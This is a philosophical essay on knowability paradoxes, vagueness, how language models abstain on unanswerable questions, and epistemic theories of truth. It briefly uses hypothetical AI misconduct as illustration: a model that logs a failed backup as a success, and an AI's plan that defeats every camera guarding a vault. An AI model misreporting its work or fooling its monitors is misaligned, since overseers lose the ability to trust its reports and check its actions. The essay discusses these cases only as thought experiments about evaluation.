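Dummett accepted these consequences and proposed to read "not A" as "we could never, even in principle, be in a position to assert A". Goodsell and colleagues reply that there are surely rocks deep underground that nobody will ever think about, though nobody can point to one without thinking about it. On Dummett's reading, it therefore becomes plausible to say that there is no such rock. They conclude that he has misread "not", and they seem to be right.

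Another version of the proof avoids Dummett's doubts about bivalence by starting from a mathematical question that a known method would settle. Florio and Murzi (2009), in *The Paradox of Idealisation*, consider questions too long for minds like ours to work through, such as whether some enormous number is prime. Most anti-realists, including Dummett, agree that the number is either prime or not, since a more powerful mind could finish the calculation. Let q be the true answer, and suppose that no mind that powerful exists. Then "q, and no mind that powerful exists" is true. But only such a mind could know q, so if anybody knew the whole statement, its second half would be false. An anti-realist could reply that such minds do exist, but then a principle about the nature of truth would depend on which minds happen to exist.

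### Restricting the principle

Other anti-realists accept the proof but weaken the principle. Neil Tennant limited it to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which he called Cartesian. "The jar held an even number of coins" is Cartesian, but adding "and nobody ever knows that it did" produces a statement that isn't. The limited principle doesn't apply to that statement, so line 2 of the proof no longer follows.

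Critics complained that Tennant had no reason to restrict his principle this way except to escape the proof. He replied that realists and anti-realists were never really arguing about statements whose logical form makes them unknowable. I think that describes the debate fairly, but his restricted principle has other problems.

Williamson attacked it in *Tennant on knowable truth* (2000). Suppose that there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let n be the number of books now on his desk. Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its "if" part is false, so both of these are true:

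- There is pottery there, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is even.
- There is pottery there, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is odd.

If both are Cartesian, somebody could know each of them. If somebody knew the "even" statement, they would know about the pottery, so n would be even. But n is a particular number, say 13, and if it is even in any possible situation, it is even in all of them. The same reasoning shows that n is also odd. Tennant answered that "13 is even" is a contradiction, so the "even" statement is not Cartesian. Whether his answer works depends on whether the truths of arithmetic count as truths of logic, which philosophers have disputed for more than a century.

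*What One May Come to Know*, by van Benthem, gives a simpler objection, adapted here to a coin toss. A coin has landed heads, and Ann hasn't looked. It is then true that "either it is heads and Ann hasn't ruled out tails, or Ann knows that it is tails". This statement is also Cartesian, because Ann could know it if the coin had landed tails and she had seen it. But since the coin landed heads, she can't come to know it. If she learns that it landed heads, she rules out tails, and both halves of the statement are false. So even a truth that passes Tennant's test may be impossible for the person concerned to know.

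In 2001, Dummett restricted the principle to "basic" statements and defined the truth of all other statements in terms of those. For example, "p and q" is true if p is true and q is true, whether or not anybody could know both together. This blocks line 2, but the principle then no longer guarantees that many compound statements are knowable, even when people can plainly know them. Dummett also did not settle whether "somebody knows that p" is basic. If it is, other versions of the paradox may return.

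*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan, 2026) is the most recent attempt. Fan keeps the words "every truth is knowable" but restricts "every truth" to propositions that a finite mind can steadily consider as candidates for knowledge. This excludes "P, and nobody ever knows it", because nobody could coherently treat it as a candidate. Fan gives a model in which every truth in this narrower range is knowable and some are unknown, so the restriction blocks the proof.

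But Fan also allows that a proposition about a past event that left no recoverable trace is a candidate for knowledge, even though nobody could gather enough evidence to know it. Any true proposition of this kind, such as one about Socrates's sneeze, would be a counterexample to the principle Fan wants to save.

### An error the reviewer will never know of

Church's original report was about what one person can know at one time, and the proof also works for a single knower. *Logics for Knowability* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "it is raining, but Alice does not know it". Alice can't know this, but Bob can, if he knows that she is unaware of the rain. If Bob tells her, she learns that it is raining, and the statement becomes false.

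Suppose an AI model keeps a log of a company's backups and records one failed backup as a success. A human reviewer has approved the log. She retires tomorrow, and the company will delete the log next week. The sentence "This log contains an error that the reviewer will never know of" may well be true.

The sentence can be read as the claim that the log contains an error and the reviewer will never know that it does. She cannot know that this claim is true, because she would then know that the log contains an error, which contradicts the claim's second half. The model can know it without contradiction. It could learn of the error from the backup server, and infer from the reviewer's retirement and the deletion date that she will never hear of it.

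An experienced reviewer may know that a long log contains some error that she will never find. The proof does not apply to that claim, because she can still know that the log contains errors. It applies only if the second half of the sentence states that she does not know the first half is true.

If the model convinced her of the error, the sentence would have been false all along, since it was about what she would *never* know. She could still learn a dated version of it. Lindström's *Situations, Truth and Knowability* has an example of a man who knows today that he had an even number of books yesterday and that he didn't know it then. Similarly, the reviewer could learn on Friday that the log contained an error on Monday and that she didn't know about it on Monday.

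She could mark the undated sentence "correct" only by luck or by mistake, because she could never know it to be true. A colleague who had planted the error and never told her could grade the sentence correctly. So a sentence can be true, and someone else can be able to check it, even though a particular evaluator could never know it. If the sentence were about an error that *nobody* will ever know of, the colleague could not know it to be true either, and neither could the model, if models count as knowers.

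This is enough to refute the claim that every truth is knowable, but it has little practical importance. The company wants to know whether the log contains an error, and the reviewer could find that out by comparing it with the server. The sentence she cannot know adds only a remark about her own ignorance. In practice, when people can't check an answer, it is usually because somebody has tampered with the camera, the calculation is too long, or the evidence is gone.

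The logician Greg Restall proposed a weaker principle that the proof does not refute: every truth is equivalent to a conjunction of statements, each of which somebody could know. The statement about the jar satisfies this principle, because somebody could have known that the number was even, and somebody could have known that nobody would ever find out. An anti-realist can accept Restall's principle and still deny that there are lost facts about Socrates. The realist needs an example of a single, simple truth that nobody could know, and the Church–Fitch proof does not provide one.

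## How to tell an unknowable answer from no answer

The family's coin jar held a definite number of coins, so a realist would say that "Was the number even?" has an answer, though nobody will learn it. Other questions may have no answer. If a man has lost much of his hair but not all of it, perhaps neither "he is bald" nor "he is not bald" is correct.

If a question has no answer, a grader who marks "yes" correct teaches the model something arbitrary, and finding more records would not show which reply to reward instead.

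### Where answers go missing

Vague words are the most familiar source of questions that may have no answer. In *Vagueness* (2003), Varzi points out that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but that neither our concept of baldness nor our use of the word specifies the exact number of hairs that separates bald from not bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stranger example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him.

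A question containing an ambiguous word may have a different answer for each of the word's meanings. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) recounts a nineteenth-century New York court case about whether whale oil is fish oil. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. People at the time commonly called any sea creature a fish, but the defendant pointed out that whales are mammals. The court sided with the inspector.

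A question can also leave out a detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A model cannot work out the dose without the dog's weight. There is still a correct dose, because the dog has a weight, and the owner could find it by weighing the dog. An underspecified question lacks an answer only if nothing about the asker or the situation supplies the missing detail.

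Some questions, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", presuppose something false. Philosophers disagree about how to classify statements with false presuppositions. Bertrand Russell counted "the present king of France is bald" as false, because it implies that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false, because the question of whether the king is bald does not arise if there is no king.

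Aristotle wondered whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. If the future is open, perhaps it is neither, but there will be an answer by tomorrow evening. Waiting will not settle whether a fair coin that nobody ever tossed would have landed heads. If nothing about the imagined toss favors either side, the two outcomes seem equally close to what actually happened. The philosopher David Lewis held that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are then both false, while Robert Stalnaker held that neither is true or false.

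In mathematics, the standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute it nor prove it. Gödel thought it was still either true or false, and that better axioms might reveal which. Others think the axioms describe many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others.

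Moral questions are at least as disputed. List and colleagues observe that practically all moral theories forbid torturing babies but disagree about "trolley problems", such as whether you may push one person into the path of a runaway trolley to save five. One of the theories may be right about the trolley, or there may be no fact that makes any of them right.

### One borderline case, two verdicts

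Suppose Tom has 9,000 hairs, where a full head has roughly 100,000. A man with 100,000 hairs is not bald, and it seems that losing one hair never makes a man bald. But if we apply that principle 100,000 times, we conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald. This is a sorites paradox. Mahtani (2018) gives the version with heaps of grains in *Vagueness*, and notes that any theory of vagueness has to offer a solution.

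Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that the principle is false and that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, which we cannot know. Counting Tom's hairs doesn't help, because we don't know where the boundary is. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how everybody uses the word "bald". Slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing, so somebody who guessed the right number would be right by luck.

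Williamson supports this with the general principle that knowledge requires reliability about similar cases. You can know that a man is bald only if any man you could easily confuse with him is bald too. Suppose that whenever a man is bald, we can know it. We could easily confuse a bald man with a man who has one more hair, so the second man must be bald too, and so must the next, all the way to a full head of hair. That is absurd, so some men must be bald without our being able to know it.

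Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, doubted the principle. He imagined a digital speedometer that always shows "10 m.p.h." when the car is within a certain margin of that speed. Outside the margin it sometimes shows the same reading, depending on whether the car is speeding up or slowing down. The reading is therefore reliable inside the margin but unreliable just outside it. A person's judgments could work the same way. If Wright is correct, Williamson has not shown that we must be ignorant of the boundary, although a boundary could still exist.

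Supervaluationists deny that "bald" has a single correct boundary. They consider every acceptable way of making the word precise, called a sharpening. A statement is true if it is true on all sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose there are three acceptable sharpenings, on which a man is bald if he has fewer than 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 hairs. Tom, with 9,000, is bald on two of them but not on the third, so "Tom is bald" is neither true nor false. But "Tom is either bald or not bald" is true, because it is true on all three.

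This also resolves the paradox, since each sharpening has some point at which losing one hair makes a man bald. But it has the odd consequence that some number of hairs truly marks the boundary, even though this isn't true of any particular number.

Why not let the majority of sharpenings decide, and call Tom bald by two votes to one? List and colleagues show that this can produce contradictions. Suppose that Tom is bald and tall on one sharpening, bald but not tall on another, and tall but not bald on a third. By majority vote he is bald and he is tall, but he is not both. (The same thing can happen when three human graders vote on related statements.)

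They also prove that supervaluationism is the only way of combining the sharpenings that meets five conditions:

- It gives a result whatever the sharpenings say, provided that each obeys classical logic.
- Whatever follows from true statements is true.
- If the sharpenings agree about every statement, the result agrees with them.
- The result for a statement depends only on what the sharpenings say about that statement.
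- Every sharpening can make a difference to the result.

Epistemicism in effect makes truth depend on a single sharpening, which violates the last condition. An epistemicist will accept this, because if one boundary is correct, the others should make no difference. The theorem therefore shows where the two views disagree, but not which is right.

An epistemicist thinks "Is Tom bald?" has an answer that nobody can know, like "Did Socrates sneeze?" That answer would be a simple unknowable truth, of the kind the Church–Fitch proof didn't provide. A supervaluationist thinks the question has no answer. Both would accept the reply "he is a borderline case", so a developer could reward that reply without taking sides. But they would disagree about whether the reply "yes" might have been right.

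### Four tests

One test is whether a better-placed observer could settle the question, given any location, any time and any instrument. If such an observer could find out, the question has an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction among borderline cases. Most cannot be settled by some means but could be settled by others, while an absolute borderline case cannot be settled by any means.

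A "no" on this test is weak evidence that there is no answer. By a realist's standards, the statement "The jar held an even number of coins and nobody ever knows it" can be true, yet no witness could establish it. A "yes" can also mislead. Someone on the shore tomorrow can see whether there is a sea battle, but that doesn't show that the question already has an answer today.

One test is to list the ways of making the question more exact and check whether each version has an answer. If each does, the problem was the wording. The test works well for the question of whether whale oil is fish oil. The answer is yes if "fish" means any sea creature and no if the word excludes whales.

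Filling in the wording works less well for vague words. If we replace "Is Tom bald?" with "Does Tom have fewer than 10,000 hairs?", the new question has a clear answer, but an epistemicist will say that we have changed the question, since Tom was already bald or not before we picked a number. Filling in the wording once may also not be enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates choosing between a word's meanings from applying one meaning to a case, and gives "harmful" as an example of a word that raises both problems. Even after we decide to talk only about emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark was harmful.

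One test is to imagine a complete description of everything except the answer itself. If the question would still be open, it has no answer. A full record of the air in Socrates's cell would settle whether he sneezed there, so that question has an answer even if we can never know it. But if Tom is a borderline case of baldness, we would still be unsure whether he is bald after a complete description of his scalp and of everything anyone has ever said about baldness.

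The test goes wrong because a description can leave a question open in two senses. The facts may not determine the answer, or they may determine it in a way nobody can work out. Epistemicists think the second is true of vague words, because usage determines their boundaries in a way too complicated for us to trace. It is also unclear what belongs in the description. If it includes moral facts, it settles the trolley problem trivially, but if it leaves them out, a moral realist can object that it omits the relevant facts.

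**Must a disagreement involve someone's cognitive shortcoming?** If two people disagree about a real fact, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way, perhaps through bad eyesight, faulty reasoning or missing evidence. Wright says a subject has cognitive command if we can tell, just from what its statements mean, that every disagreement about it must be like this, except those that come from vagueness. He applies this condition to whole subjects rather than single questions.

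Wright's main contrast is with comedy. Two people can hear the same joke, understand it equally well, and disagree about whether it is funny. Anyone who insists that one of them has made a cognitive mistake has to suppose that people have a special faculty for detecting funniness, and Wright thinks they should then explain how that faculty works.

Mark Sainsbury objected that we often credit people with such abilities without an account of this kind. Chicken sexers, for example, can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Wright replied that we trust chicken sexers because we can find out a chick's sex in other ways, but we have no independent check on the sense of humor.

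Williamson raised a more basic difficulty. If I think the joke is funny, I must think you are mistaken to deny it, and being mistaken is a shortcoming. Wright therefore has to say which mistakes count as *cognitive* shortcomings, which is hard to do without first deciding which subjects are matters of fact.

The table applies all four tests to the examples.

| | Did Socrates sneeze? | Is Tom bald? | Is whale oil fish oil? | May you push one person to save five? |
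|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a better-placed witness settle it? | Yes, a jailer at the bedside | No, even by counting hairs | Only by finding out which meaning the asker intended | No agreed observation would |
| Does filling in the wording settle it? | No, the wording is already clear | Yes, but perhaps by changing the question | Yes | Only by building in a moral theory |
| Would all further facts leave it open? | No | Yes for a supervaluationist, no for an epistemicist | No, if they show what the asker meant | Depends on whether there are moral facts |
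| Must a disagreement involve a cognitive shortcoming? | Yes | No verdict, because Wright exempts vagueness | No, each side may be right about its own meaning | Yes for a moral realist, no for someone who traces morality to sentiment |

The tests work best on the whale oil question, where they all indicate that the problem is the wording. They are least useful for the trolley question, because nearly every result there depends on a view about morality that we must already hold.

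### Why no test is neutral

The results for the sneeze look decisive, but they depend on counting a witness in 399 BC as a means of verification, which stricter anti-realists reject. A realist thinks the question would have an answer even if no witness had been possible.

Wright (1998) suggests in *Truth* that people whose powers of reflection are only modestly better than ours may always be able to answer questions of moral principle. Questions about the distant past would require much more elaborate idealizations, perhaps even time travel, which may not make sense. For an anti-realist who ties truth to what suitably idealized people could know, the trolley problem may therefore have a better claim to an answer than Socrates's sneeze does, although most people would rank them the other way round.

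Cognitive command might seem to avoid this dispute, because it concerns the causes of disagreement. Barton explains in *Warrant and Objectivity* that Wright separates it from the question of whether all truths are knowable. For example, if a joke is funny, we can presumably find that out, yet people may disagree about whether it is funny without any cognitive shortcoming.

For facts beyond anyone's reach, however, the test assumes what it was supposed to establish. Wright says that if two people disagree about such a fact, the limits of their abilities count as a shortcoming. But those limits are a shortcoming only if there was a fact to miss. Someone who denies that there was one will say that the two people were able to learn everything there was to know. Likewise, Gödel would have said that mathematicians cannot yet see whether the continuum hypothesis is true, while his opponents would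 say that mathematicians have already seen everything relevant.

### Whether language models make the distinction

*AbstentionBench* is the usual starting point for evidence about models. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly, along with others that it should answer. They sorted the questions to decline into six groups: those that have unknown answers, rest on false premises, have answers that may have changed since training, are subjective, concern a context with missing details, or leave unclear what the user wants. A question counted as "unknown" only if nobody could answer it even with further details.

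The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. A smaller model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The models did well on questions with unknown answers but struggled with the other groups of questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made them worse at abstaining. One version of Llama abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have before this training and 46% after it. For a Qwen model, the rate fell from 71% to 43%. Both became slightly more accurate on the questions that did have answers.

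These numbers measure how often models decline to answer, not whether they decline for the right reason. For a subjective question, the judge's instructions accept either "there is no single objective answer" or "the answer is not known". A model that treated every moral question as having a correct but unknown answer could therefore get full marks. Kirichenko and colleagues also left out a set of counterfactual questions because it was unclear whether a model should abstain or speculate.

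Later work has often kept this limitation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same rule for subjective questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that abstains with a fixed "I don't know", so its abstentions on *AbstentionBench* look the same whether the answer is unknown or the question is subjective.

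Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, came closer to testing the distinction. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and asked them to answer, to say that the question had no unique answer, or to say that it had one but that they were unable to find it. The researchers scored the use of each of the last two responses out of 100, with penalties for both missed cases and false alarms. On questions that require factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at recognizing questions with no unique answer but only 29 at recognizing its own limits.

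On mathematical problems, the version of a large Qwen model that reasons at length solved 80.0% of the answerable ones, against 78.9% for the ordinary version, but it scored zero for recognizing its own limits, where the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained heavily on solvable problems learn to work as if a solution exists, and to report a fault in the question when they don't find one. They also found that rewarding a model for naming the right source of its uncertainty improved its performance on the other questions too, even though the training used only rewritten mathematics problems.

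Their categories still don't quite match the distinction between questions with unknowable answers and questions with no answer. Many of their defective questions come from the SelfAware collection, which includes "Did we invent math or discover it?" Philosophers disagree about whether that question has an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues had excluded SelfAware because it mixes several kinds of unanswerable question without labeling them.

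A model might represent the difference internally even if its replies don't show it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In each of 11 models, they looked for a single direction in internal activity that separates these questions from answerable ones before the model starts to reply. The direction scored 0.939 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the models often answered anyway, for example by giving the cotangent as 0. When Du and Hu pushed some models' activity along this direction, the models became more likely to point out the problem, and pushing the other way made them less likely to. This is good evidence that the models had information they weren't using, at least where a formal rule makes an answer impossible.

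Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, asked whether models represent "nobody knows" differently from "information is missing". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect unanswerable questions from the internal activity of six models. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on another, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. Probes trained on questions from the SelfAware dataset scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets.

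The wording of the questions may explain this result, which otherwise looks like evidence for two separate representations. A classifier that saw only the words could pick out SelfAware's unanswerable questions with a score of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the models' internal activity that the words predicted, the SelfAware probes did noticeably better on mathematics in three of the six models. They concluded that the matter is unresolved.

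Even a clear result would not have tested the philosophical distinction, because the "nobody knows" questions mix unsolved problems with controversial and counterfactual ones, some of which may have no answer. A better experiment would use cases on which realists and most anti-realists agree. For example, it could compare a lost measurement that somebody once took with an ambiguous question whose asker had no particular meaning in mind.

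## Truth as what an ideal evaluator would accept

Developers can't score an answer against a truth that no evaluator can check. They might instead aim for the answer an imagined evaluator would accept if it had more time, information or help than any real person has. An epistemic theory of truth goes further and identifies truth with what such an evaluator would accept. On this theory, "Socrates sneezed" is true if people placed well enough to judge would believe it. The theory allows that everyone may be wrong now, but not that people would still be wrong under good enough conditions.

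### Agreement at the end of inquiry

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he observed that scientists had measured the speed of light by very different methods, some using the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others using equipment on the ground. As the methods improved, the results moved towards a single value. He expected the same of any question that people investigate for long enough, and wrote that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

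Peirce did not want truth to depend on what any particular people think. Human stubbornness might delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim until our species died out. The true opinion would still be the one that a later species would reach if it investigated far enough.

Peirce also considered facts that history has lost, and replied that we are not justified in assuming that any clear question would stay unsolved forever. He noted that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. But we could learn this because starlight still reaches us, while Socrates's sneeze left nothing to study. Peirce seems to have become less confident over time. Christopher Hookway, in *Truth and Reality*, finds that Peirce's later writings put much less weight on the claim that inquiry will reach the truth on any matter.

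Philosophers now usually discuss a version that makes no prediction about where inquiry will end up:

P is true if and only if, if conditions were ideal for finding things out, everyone who investigated P would believe it.

Wright doubts that Peirce ever clearly held this view, although it goes by his name.

### Good conditions for each question

Putnam defended a similar view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), before the change of mind that led to his Lizzie Borden example. He called truth an idealization of rational acceptability, and compared ideal conditions for judging a statement to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about even though none exist. Truth in this sense depends on what somebody could justify under ideal conditions, rather than on what anyone can justify here and now.

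Many readers took this for Peirce's view. In 1990 Putnam replied that he had never imagined one set of conditions that would be ideal for answering every question. To judge "there is a chair in my study", he said, it's enough to be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head, and to look. His formula therefore uses different conditions for different statements:

P is true if and only if, if someone judged P under conditions good enough for judging P, they would believe it.

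Peirce's formula needs a master key that opens every door, and Putnam's needs only that every door has some key.

Unanswerable questions are a problem for both formulas, much as they were for the knowability principle. If even ideal inquirers would believe neither P nor "not P", the formulas count P and "not P" as untrue, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, the theory apparently has to guarantee that ideal inquirers could settle every question, and nobody can guarantee that.

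Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, avoids this problem by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which "if there is no evidence for P, then there is evidence for 'not P'" doesn't imply that there is evidence for either P or "not P". This is a serious drawback, because intuitionistic negation sounds strange in claims about coins in a jar.

A grading scheme can have a simpler version of the same problem. If it marks as false every claim that an ideal evaluator wouldn't accept, it will mark both "Socrates sneezed" and "Socrates did not sneeze" as false. It also needs a verdict of "cannot tell".

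### Justification that lasts

Wright thought that Peirce and Putnam had idealized the wrong thing. They imagined a perfect state of information. He started from ordinary, imperfect states and asked whether the justification they provide would last. He called the resulting property superassertibility:

P is superassertible if and only if some state of information that people could reach justifies asserting P, and every improvement on that state still justifies it.

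A statement is superassertible if it is justified and no later discovery would overturn the justification. Superassertibility therefore doesn't require inquiry to have an end. Hoffmann points out in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability* that people in 1050 may have been justified in saying that the sun revolves around the earth. Better astronomy later removed that justification, so the statement was never superassertible.

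Williamson objected with statements of the form "q, and nobody ever has a justification for q", which are related to the Church–Fitch statement. Nobody could be justified in asserting the whole of such a statement, so none of them is superassertible, yet some of them must be true. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple*, answered that he had proposed superassertibility as a model of truth only for subjects whose truths are all knowable. Comedy may be one such subject. "Nobody will ever have a reason to call this joke funny" is no counterexample there, because it is a claim about people's reasons, and somebody can make it without making a comic judgment. The restriction is reasonable, but it means we can't use superassertibility to determine whether some other subject has unknowable truths.

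Hoffmann's further counterexamples include the matter inside a black hole and the exact position and momentum of a particle. The particle is a weak example, since on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics it has no exact position and momentum at the same time. The black hole is harder to dismiss, because a claim about what is inside still seems to be true or false even though no information gets out. A defender of Wright could say that someone who fell in might see the matter, though she could never report it. The defender would then have to count evidence that nobody outside could ever have.

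Philosophers also dispute whether superassertibility behaves as truth must, even in favorable cases. "It is true that P" must hold exactly when P does, and *Superassertibility and the Equivalence Schema* (2007) argues that Wright's attempt to prove that superassertibility meets this condition fails.

An evaluator who used lasting justification as a test would have to decide which improvements in information to consider. If the AI's plan defeats every camera the vault's owners add, "the diamond is on the pedestal" stays justified through every improvement they make. But the claim isn't superassertible in Wright's sense, because someone who walked in and looked would have better information than all the cameras together provide.

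### Plantinga's proof

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, argued in 1982 that theories like Peirce's have an absurd consequence. Let Q be the statement "conditions are ideal for finding things out". The proof applies the theory to Q itself. In Wright's simplified version it runs:

1. P is true if and only if, if conditions were ideal, people would believe P. This is the theory, and it is supposed to hold necessarily, because it explains what "true" means.
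2. Q is true if and only if, if conditions were ideal, people would believe Q. This is line 1 with Q in place of P.
3. Suppose that conditions are ideal but people don't believe that they are. Then Q is true, so by line 2 people would believe Q if conditions were ideal. Conditions are ideal, so people do believe Q, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So it is impossible for conditions to be ideal without people believing that they are.
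5. So if conditions were ideal, people would believe Q.
6. By line 2, Q is true. Conditions are already ideal.

Nobody thinks conditions are already ideal. Plantinga went on to argue that if truth is what an ideal judge would accept, conditions must be ideal in every possible situation, so an ideal judge must exist in all of them. He concluded that the only sensible way to hold this theory is to believe in God.

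A defender could keep only half of the theory: if P is true, then people would believe it under ideal conditions. This blocks line 6, which uses the other half. But then people might believe something false under ideal conditions, which the theory was supposed to rule out. Changing the logic doesn't help much either, since the proof also works in intuitionistic logic, as Brogaard and Salerno (2005) show in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*.

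Putnam's topic-by-topic formula looks safer, because line 2 assumes that the conditions described by Q are the right ones for judging Q. Conditions suited to judging chairs may not be suited to judging whether conditions are good. Wright replied that sometimes the same conditions may suit both. For example, being in your study with the lights on and a clear head helps you check that those conditions hold.

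Brogaard and Salerno found a case that doesn't depend on such details. Let S be "conditions are good enough for judging at least one statement". If conditions are good enough for judging S, they are good enough for judging at least one statement, so S is true. If this conditional replaces the assumption in line 2, the proof still works and shows that S is true in every possible situation. But conditions can be good for judging something only if there is somebody to judge it. Putnam's formula therefore implies that a universe without minds is impossible, which is less dramatic than Plantinga's conclusion but still hard to believe.

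### When the test changes the answer

The mistake is easier to see in a simpler example, the statement "ideal conditions will never obtain", which is probably true. According to Peirce's formula, the statement is true if and only if people would believe it under ideal conditions. But people in ideal conditions wouldn't believe it, so the formula makes the statement false and implies that ideal conditions will obtain some day. An account of the word "true" shouldn't be able to predict this.

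The formula goes wrong because ideal conditions would change the fact being judged. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, the mistake of explaining how things are by what a test would show when carrying out the test could change them.

The same thing can happen with ordinary statements. Suppose a concert hall is empty. Someone standing in it with the lights on would be well placed to judge whether it is empty, and would say that it isn't, because she is there. By Putnam's formula, "the hall is empty" would then be false, even though the hall is empty. We could specify that she looks through a window instead, but we would first have to notice the problem. "There is a piano in the hall" doesn't have this problem, because going in to look doesn't affect whether a piano is there.

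### Wright's repair

Wright found the right form for the theory by thinking about an all-knowing being, one that believes every truth and no falsehoods. If there were such a being, it would believe exactly the things that would *then* be true. This doesn't mean that P is true if and only if an all-knowing being would believe P if there were one. That can't be right, because it makes "there is no all-knowing being" false by definition.

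The theory of truth can make the same change:

If people judged P under good enough conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it.

B(P) means that people believe P, Q means that conditions are good enough for judging P, and □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The old formula was P ↔ (Q □→ B(P)), and the new one is Q □→ (P ↔ B(P)).

The statement "ideal conditions will never obtain" is no longer a counterexample. Under ideal conditions it would be false and people wouldn't believe it, so truth and belief would match. Similarly, if the woman is standing in the hall, "the hall is empty" is false and she doesn't believe it. The repair also covers statements like "the jar held an even number of coins and nobody ever knows it", because anyone who judged one properly would make it false and wouldn't believe it.

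The new formula is weaker than the old one. It relates truth to belief only within the imagined situation, and Wright accepts that it can't be an analysis of truth. To infer what is actually true from what people would believe in that situation, we also have to know that the imagined conditions wouldn't change the fact. We can usually assume that about a piano or a diamond, but not about whether a hall is empty.

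The formula would also be trivial if "good enough conditions" meant whatever conditions guarantee the right answer, because even the most extreme realist could then accept it. Wright therefore asks for conditions that somebody could spell out by building on our ordinary idea of what careful judgment requires, such as good light, working eyes and sobriety. Science may add to the list, for example by discovering a new way observations go wrong. Wright admits this is vague and doesn't claim that anyone can already write out the full list for every statement.

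As in Wright's reply about Lizzie Borden, we need not be able to reach the ideal conditions ourselves, so a claim can be true even if all the evidence available today fails to establish it. To explain why we can't recognize such a truth, we have to describe what limits us, such as a short life or a problem that is too hard for us, and in doing so we start to describe someone better placed to recognize it. The formula rules out only truths that even someone in the best possible position would miss.

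Williamson raised a further difficulty in correspondence with Wright. Even an expert cyclist sometimes falls off on a good road for no particular reason, and a person's judgment might fail in the same way under the best conditions. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, similarly objects that many of our tests can fail even under ideal conditions. Wright answers that belief would *usually* match the truth, and that repeated trials would settle on one verdict. He thereby gives up the claim that truth and ideal belief match perfectly. This matters little for grading, since a grader's verdicts only need to be right nearly all the time.

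### Considered judgment

Paul Christiano, who helped to devise the vault example, came to the idea of an ideal verdict for a practical reason. If somebody could define the right answer to any question, they could build a machine that works out the right answer to "What should I do?" and acts on it. He proposes a definition in *Implementing our considered judgment*.

A person gets a question and a few days to work on it. They can run experiments, write programs and talk to friends. They also have a helper, which instantly answers any other question with the person's own considered judgment about it. That judgment is what the person would have concluded if they had spent the same few days on the other question, with the same helper. Write J(q) for the helper's answer to a question q, and R(q, J) for the answer the person writes down after working on q with that helper. Then J gives the person's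 considered judgment if

J(q) = R(q, J) for every question q.

This describes a fixed point, though it looks circular. A fixed point here is a set of answers that the person would leave unchanged after using them. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if the helper may choose some of its answers at random.

Christiano uses chess to show that even a weak player's considered judgment could be perfect. To find out whether White can win from some position, the player asks the helper about each position White could move to. The considered judgment about each of those depends on the positions one move further on, and so on until checkmate, where anybody can see who has won.

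This resembles superassertibility more than any other theory of truth, because in both cases a good answer is one that survives more thought. But Wright also required that something justify the answer in the first place, which a fixed point doesn't need. Suppose that two drawn chess positions can turn into each other as the players shuffle their pieces back and forth, and that the person judges each position only by asking about the other. If the helper says "White wins" about both, the person will agree, and they will also agree if it says "Black wins" about both. Christiano warns about such loops. He also warns that a fixed point could be an answer so disruptive that anybody who read it would give that same answer to whatever question they were working on.

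The definition does well on Wright's demand for detail, specifying how long the person has, what they may do and how large a file they may write their answer in. It doesn't require the person to be right, so they can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Christiano grants that his considered judgment of Mars's exact weight would be inaccurate unless he had the data or could collect it in a few days.

Imagining the process can also change the answer. For example, the real answer to "Will this person ever spend a day thinking about Etruscan pottery?" may be no, but in the imagined process they are doing it now. A careful person could still answer about the real world, as long as they understood that nobody was really consulting them.

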